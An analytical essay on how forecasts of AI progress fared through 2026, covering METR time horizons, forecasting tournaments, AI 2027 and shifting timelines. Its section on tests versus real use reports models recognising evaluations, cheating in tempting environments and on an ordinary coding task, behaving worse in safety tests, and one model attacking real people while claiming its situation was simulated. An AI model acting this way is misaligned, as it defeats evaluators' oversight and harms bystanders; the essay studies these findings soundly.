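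Progress has sped up on tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has shown a similar break elsewhere. Revenue is a rough test outside benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Even if both rates stay steady, combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with ten times the revenue of one growing tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

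Measurement is also getting less precise. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of a leading early-2025 model ran from 29 to 93 minutes, a range equal to about a year of progress at the old pace. The interval for Opus 4.6 covered about two years of progress at that pace. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of the longest it had to guess how long a person would take. If those guesses increasingly overestimate the time needed as tasks get longer, growth in time horizons will appear to speed up even if it hasn't.

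METR responded in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' judgement is still behind their coding, but measuring how fast it is improving would require results from the same tasks at several dates.

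### A faster trend and a change in what drives it

The speed-up may not last, because reinforcement learning becomes harder to scale up as its share of training compute grows. A company that uses 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that part tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once the share reaches half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Popst thinks the recent pace may reflect a temporary catch-up of this kind, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason. Anthropic's results up to October 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, though its analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted.

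Whether the pace lasts depends on what drives it, which can't be read from a trend line. Anthropic's safety policy treats pace and cause separately. As Cotra describes it, the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI's work plausibly be the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

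If a better training method raised the pace, progress may continue along a steeper line or slow again once the method has been fully scaled up. If AI is doing the research, each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner. In an invented example, one forecaster expects a steady gain of 30 points a year, while another expects a pace that starts at 21 points a year and rises by 0.68 points a year for every point gained. Their forecasts differ by only 2.5 points at six months, which is within the error of most scores, and both show a gain of 30 points at one year. At two years, the first forecast is 60 points and the second is 89.

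Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if AI did not add much research labour, a given amount of research must have produced more progress than before, which also makes a later feedback loop more likely. Some of the faster progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, probably did come from research becoming easier in this way.

The next year or two should help distinguish between the explanations. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should follow a straight line from late 2025, as OpenAI's did after 2024, and companies that use little AI in their research should be able to get the same speed-up from the same training methods. If METR is right about the 80%, Anthropic's line should keep bending upward as its models improve, unless the shortage of computing power for experiments starts to slow its researchers.

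## How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Anyone forecasting AI in the past few years had to decide how far to trust the older, slower trend. Many people published forecasts with dates and probabilities, and enough of those dates have passed to compare AI specialists with skilled general forecasters. Most people in both groups underestimated AI progress. But a few prominent forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred, and forecasters expected too much of some other technologies.

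### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

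Four of the outcomes concerned AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
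| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, enough for a silver medal, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold.

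The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that would probably miss all of them. It is therefore safer to treat the outcomes as closer to a single test, which favours the experts by about three to one. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The experts were surprised too, because they had given each outcome a probability below 50%.

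Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forecasters' wariness of predicting large changes may partly explain their AI forecasts, but probably not fully, because both groups expected too much change on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecast was 32 times that amount among superforecasters and 60 times among experts.

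Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their advantage on AI may come partly from a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, and the AI results alone can't separate knowledge from optimism.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two rules that require no expertise: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. Expertise and forecasting skill did help, since educated members of the public did far worse than either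 group.

Accuracy on these questions is little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

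### When AI would solve a great mathematical problem

The largest forecasting error was about mathematics. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Since 2023 it has asked them when AI will be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, without further human input. In the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

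On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that the work used up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it while working with internal Claude models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

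The median researcher expected a solution in about 29 years, but it took 21 months. If a forecaster thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Someone who makes 25 such forecasts should expect one of the problems to be solved this early, so this result alone would not prove the forecaster unreasonable.

The 2054 forecast is also less reliable than it looks, because answers to these surveys depend heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 the researchers asked some of the 2,778 respondents for the year in which machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others for the chance of this by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first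 wording and 34 with the second. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. But even if a different wording had halved the expected wait for a solution to a great mathematical problem, the median would still have been about 2039.

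Researchers misjudged both the pace of AI progress and which tasks would be hard for AI. In 2023 they expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI solved one in 2026, only three years after the forecast, so the 20-year gap was wrong. They may have judged a task's difficulty by how few people can do it, since far fewer people can prove a great theorem than can write a popular book. That cue works well for people, but it is a poor guide to AI if models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer.

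Another group's forecast had a better chance of being right, partly because its question was easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The experts disagreed widely, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the most confident quarter put the chance at around 81% and the least confident quarter at around 30%. For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

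In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy reasoned that computers surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so they should surpass them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recalls that listeners took this for a joke because it rested on two data points. The forecast now looks conservative, but people make many such extrapolations and remember the ones that came true, so his success is weaker evidence for simple trend lines than the tournament is.

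### Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue

Short-range forecasts did better. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people responded to an AI Digest survey asking them to predict AI scores on five benchmarks a year later. Epoch AI published the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
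| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was accurate on FrontierMath partly because of lucky timing, as many respondents had seen evidence of the faster pace of progress before they answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher figures.

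Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Most of the panel expected less. The best model reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was also well above average. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

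One of the two reasons Todd gives for these errors is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, and averaging also performed well in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations when a structural break was hard to date. But an average of the two trends is too low if the faster one continues.

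The other reason was that forecasters misread how benchmark scores rise. At the low end of a scale, steady progress tends to multiply the score instead of adding a fixed number of points. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. It gains 6 points in the first year and 24 in the second. A forecaster who expects another 6 points in the second year will guess far too low, and may conclude that progress has sped up when it hasn't.

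The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon allow a more direct comparison with the old trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Respondents forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

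If the time horizon doubled every seven months, as METR found for the period from 2019, it would rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every five months, it would reach 4.8 hours. The experts and superforecasters were therefore forecasting almost exactly the seven-month pace, although by Epoch AI's estimate time horizons had been rising faster since October 2024. They may not have extrapolated from that trend, and some may have expected faster growth but allowed for a pause.

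On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. (Todd dates this to April.) The result exceeded the public's median and came close to the other two medians with more than seven months left.

Their longer-term forecasts were even more cautious. Even at the pre-2024 pace, a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median superforecaster expected a time horizon of eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. In effect, the median expert expected progress to become slower than it had been before 2024.

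AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly all forecasters expected. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already at about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure, at the high end of the growth rates many respondents used, would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasts for the following year were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

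From results like these, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders were closest. The tournament's 2022 forecasts support the first part of that ranking, but the panel's 2026 forecasts do not. In the panel, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same figures for the end of the year, and superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so the essay is a useful guide to the record but not a systematic scoring of it.

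### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail a scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers thought this was far too fast. Ten months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had actually happened.

For each quantity, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when they published in April 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's reached that level in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, a third of the predicted pace. Across all the categories, the pace averaged about 65% of what they had predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 20 months ahead would take 31 months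 to arrive.

As more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting every prediction equally, rather than every category, would have raised the first estimate from 65% to 75%. One of the most important items is also ambiguous. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was growing slightly faster than in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only two-thirds as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

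| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result for others to check. They should have expected roughly this result, a pace somewhat below 100%. Kokotajlo and colleagues had based the scenario on the year they considered most likely, and their median dates were later because progress could be delayed by much more time than it could be brought forward. The scenario was too fast, but its error was far smaller than that of the researchers who did not expect AI to prove a great theorem until 2054.

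Company leaders made bolder claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three of their forecasts as missed: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-getting predictions, so its list is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

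The AI Digest respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They expected 2%, and the figure was about 0.6%. Todd and most other forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. The forecasts that were too slow were mainly about what models can do and how much companies earn from them.

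AI researchers have not always underestimated how soon new capabilities would arrive. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 352 researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged them "just right" overall, but Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both assessments can be true because the milestones also included tasks that AI had not mastered, such as folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. When AI Impacts asked about 18 of the same milestones again in 2022 and 2023, researchers gave later dates for 15 of them than in 2016.

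In 2016, the researchers' overall forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date had barely changed by 2022, when it was 2060, but it moved to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared.

### Whether longer experience made forecasts worse

Superforecasters learned their skill largely in geopolitics, where it is often accurate to assume that little will change. That assumption worked for most of the tournament's questions but not for those about AI. The AI specialists, who had more experience with the technology, did better on the AI questions. This is some evidence against the idea that outsiders see change in a field more clearly because they have less to unlearn.

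But it compares specialists with generalists, while the argument about entrenchment concerns the length of people's careers. A researcher who spent twenty years watching AI disappoint people might expect less of it than one who entered the field when ChatGPT came out. Grace and colleagues checked whether researchers' time in the field or number of citations affected when they expected machines to outperform humans at every task, and found no significant effect of either. The test for time in the field could have missed a difference of several years, because it split the sample into four groups of only 36 to 65 people, whose answers varied enormously.

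AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that respondents with more years in their field were slightly less worried. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. That share was 51% among those with at least ten years in their current field and 48% among those with at least twenty. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of those answers, and a person can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe while expecting it to advance quickly.

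None of these studies scores the forecasts of longer-serving researchers separately from those of newer ones, so they don't show whether long experience made forecasts worse. The AI Digest survey comes closest to a test of newcomers, since about three-quarters of its respondents had some experience in AI and 80% of those had five years or less. Respondents forecast benchmarks well, but no group of veterans answered the same questions at the same time, and the organisers had recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than the rest.

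Individual cases are mixed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the longest-serving neural network researchers, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. AI Forecast Ledger also counts this forecast as wrong. Hinton's long experience evidently did not make him too cautious about AI progress.

Researchers could run a better test with existing data. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to its 2023 survey, in which each person gave dates or probabilities for four of 39 tasks. As AI masters more of these tasks, researchers could compare the accuracy of people with different amounts of experience, if the published data include years in the field. Each task drew about 250 answers, or around 60 per group if the sample is split into four by experience, so they would have to combine many tasks. They would also have to compare people in the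 same speciality, because someone with twenty years in robotics may know less about language models than a recent graduate who works on them. Scoring the 2016 answers in the same way would show whether experienced researchers forecast better than newer ones before language models took off, and so how much accuracy they could have lost afterwards.

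## Which intuitions from earlier AI systems still hold

People who have worked with AI for years have intuitions about how fast models improve, what they can't do and how far to trust a test. Nobody has scored veterans' forecasts against newcomers', but there is a general argument for giving these intuitions less weight:

1. An intuition is reliable only in the regime in which the person learned it.
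2. Today's AI systems differ from earlier ones in ways that matter to people's intuitions about AI.
3. So judgements formed on earlier systems deserve less weight now.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition support the claim about regimes, but they have to be applied to each intuition separately, because one relation between signs and outcomes can stop holding while others still hold. When the town's main employer started to cut jobs, the loan officer could no longer treat long service there as a good sign. Missed payments were probably still a bad sign, so some of what the officer had learned in twenty years would still be useful.

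Unlike earlier AI systems, current models reason at length before they answer, work on tasks for hours and often treat a task as a possible test. These changes are easier to establish than their effect on any given intuition. Modern sofas changed how much time firefighters had before flashover without changing the physics of fire. To discount an old intuition about AI, one needs to identify the relation it depends on and find evidence that this relation has changed.

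An intuition based on a relation that has since changed deserves less weight than before, but it may still deserve more than a newcomer's guess. Pesaran and Timmermann showed that old data can still improve an estimate after the relation changes slightly.

Newcomers also don't remember earlier failed promises about AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. People who remember such predictions have a reason to ask what is different this time. Someone who started using AI in 2025 has seen only one short regime, of rapid improvement. Similarly, in the technology bubble of the 1990s, younger fund managers were the ones who chased rising prices.

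But the memory of failed promises can also mislead. It is most useful when a new promise has as little evidence as the old ones had. Today's forecasters have a measured trend in capability to extend, which Simon lacked.

### The pace of capability gains

People who trusted long-run trends are the main counterexample to the argument. Their intuition came from earlier systems and served them well through several generations of model. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, an MIT talk from about 2025, extended METR's seven-month doubling of time horizons. On that trend, a model would complete a full day's work with 50% success in early 2027. METR's very uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, roughly a year sooner. The speaker was too cautious, but anyone who believed the talk would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone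 who expected progress to stall.

This regularity might survive a change in how models work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, have also been fairly regular. Knowing this lets a forecaster work out what might end the trend, such as a shortage of chips or money, which they could not do from the past trend alone.

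Recent evidence supports the old intuition that capability keeps rising fairly steadily, but not the old estimate of how fast. The ECI has risen nearly twice as fast since the apparent break in 2024 as it did before, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a second increase in the rate.

### What models cannot do

Many intuitions about AI come from watching a model fail. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls what people thought of models' mathematical ability each year. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any high-school competition problems. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. Then AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

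Each of these limits was real, but anyone who took one as a lasting fact about AI would have been wrong within a year or two. One model's failure is weak evidence that its successors will fail in the same way, unless there is a reason to expect them to share the problem.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a limit that may last longer. He sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics, although it is starting to automate proof. A plausible reason is that a computer can check a proof, but not whether a question is profound. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask such questions. This means the limit matters less than one might think for solving stated problems, but it isn't evidence that the limit will soon disappear.

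A more general intuition, that AI's abilities are uneven, has held up better than any list of its failures. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Such lists soon go out of date, though some tasks stay hard for years. Folding laundry was on AI Impacts' list of milestones in 2016. In November 2026, when AI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted that AI-controlled robots would do such chores at roughly human speed the following year.

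### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Developers test models before release on the assumption that a model will behave in use much as it did in the test. This assumption is less safe if the model can tell testing from use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

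A model's awareness that it may be in a test may not change how it acts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out how often it does. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema notes that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

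The effect of telling a model that it is being tested can change from one model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%, but it cut Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.2's result contradicted a finding peralice had published only four days earlier, that models often don't stop cheating when a test is obvious. The new result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work and one environment that peralice chose for its large effect. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, after almost never cheating in most of the tempting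 environments, so its good record in those tests was a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

Evaluators also can't assume that models behave better in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, improving its behavior if the stated purpose was correct and worsening it if the purpose was wrong. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

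This doesn't necessarily contradict peralice's result, because the line that peralice added mentioned a benchmark of agents' behaviour and so also hinted at the purpose of the test. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

A model may also excuse bad behaviour by claiming that its situation is simulated. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence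 even if the model seems to think the test is a simulation.

Companies judge the safety of new models partly by their experience with older ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four reasons for thinking it very unlikely that its models have a severe hidden tendency to pursue harmful aims across many situations, and one is the company's experience with its earlier models. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models' tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

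Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models. Of the old intuitions considered here, the idea that a test shows what a model will do in use has held up worst. Tests still provide evidence, but an evaluator's sense of how far to trust them may be wrong by the next release.

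### How fast the economy adopts AI

Recent evidence mostly supports the intuition that businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. After Patel predicted rapid automation of AI research, a reader who uses AI every day at work replied that this was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel (2026) partly agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, having argued for a year and a half that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. One reader's experience is weak evidence, but it fits the record of forecasts, in which most people correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

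In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as extra horsepower. If AI likewise needs new laws, firms and working habits, better models alone will not transform the economy quickly. Reasoning models don't obviously change this, so an economist's experience with earlier technologies may still be a good guide.

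But people have taken up AI quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used AI every week and that it was spreading faster than the personal computer had. In some countries more than half the population used it, though across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than a tenth did. Companies' revenue from AI also grew faster than nearly all forecasters expected. So the old intuition holds for AI's effects on output and jobs, but not for how many people use AI or how much they spend on it.

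AI companies are an exception. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These companies know the tools well and can change their routines without waiting for anyone. If AI research is what speeds up AI, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms will not slow AI progress much.

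### Technical forecasters and politics

Nardo (2026, December 1) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters who were right about AI capabilities should not assume their judgement is as reliable on other questions about AI. They built their reputations when the future of AI depended mostly on technical progress, which they could predict by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs to continue. Politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will now matter more, and these forecasters have a worse record on those subjects. They have no trend line for predicting how the public will react to a serious accident, or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

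Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. He also expected a surge in AI propaganda, an internet divided along ideological lines and AI that changes people's political opinions. These either did not happen or happened much less than he feared. According to Nardo, the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

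Some of the successful forecasts were economic or social. Nardo's list of mostly technical successes includes the forecasts that AI revenue would be high enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and that companies would shape what chatbots say about their feelings. The social forecasts that failed all predicted that AI would change society faster than it did. Kokotajlo may therefore have been wrong mostly about the speed of social effects, which is a narrower problem than being unable to forecast society at all.

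Nardo also thinks forecasts are becoming less precise. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario over a weekend and described a single future five years away. *AI 2027* took a team months and looked only about two years ahead, but gave broad ranges of dates. The broad ranges could mean the future has become harder to predict, as Nardo believes, or just that forecasters have become more honest about their uncertainty.

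A forecaster's bad record on politics from 2021 to 2025 may also be weak evidence about how well they will forecast it in 2027. According to Nardo, the politics of AI was dormant until Anthropic's Mythos model changed that in mid-2026, so forecasters have hardly any record from a period when governments took AI seriously. Political scientists have seen governments respond to other shocks, and their experience might carry over better, though nobody has tested this.

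### Forecasters who changed their minds

In 2026, several prominent forecasters substantially changed their predicted dates for advanced AI. Their definitions differ, so the rows of the table are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (August 2026) | Slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027 |
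| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away (early 2026) | AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Human-level AI still 30 years away (2025) | Full automation in 2040 (median) |

Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the group's revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. By their definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

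The largest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November at under 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated new dates in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. Several of these results depend on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look, and the last one comes from a model that had just given the outcome a very low probability. The group says it published quickly because of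 the urgency, and could not reach strong conclusions about why its model had been wrong.

Patel's change of mind began with mathematics. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, Patel gave a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Patel now argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians care about new concepts as well as proofs, but AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why. Models are good at combining ideas from neighbouring fields and at trying things persistently. Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

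Progress in mathematics may not transfer to AI research. A computer can check a proof without an expensive experiment, whereas a new training method has to be tried out, and it may work on a small model but not on a large one. Progress in mathematics shows that models can solve hard problems with checkable answers, but it doesn't show how much of AI research consists of such problems.

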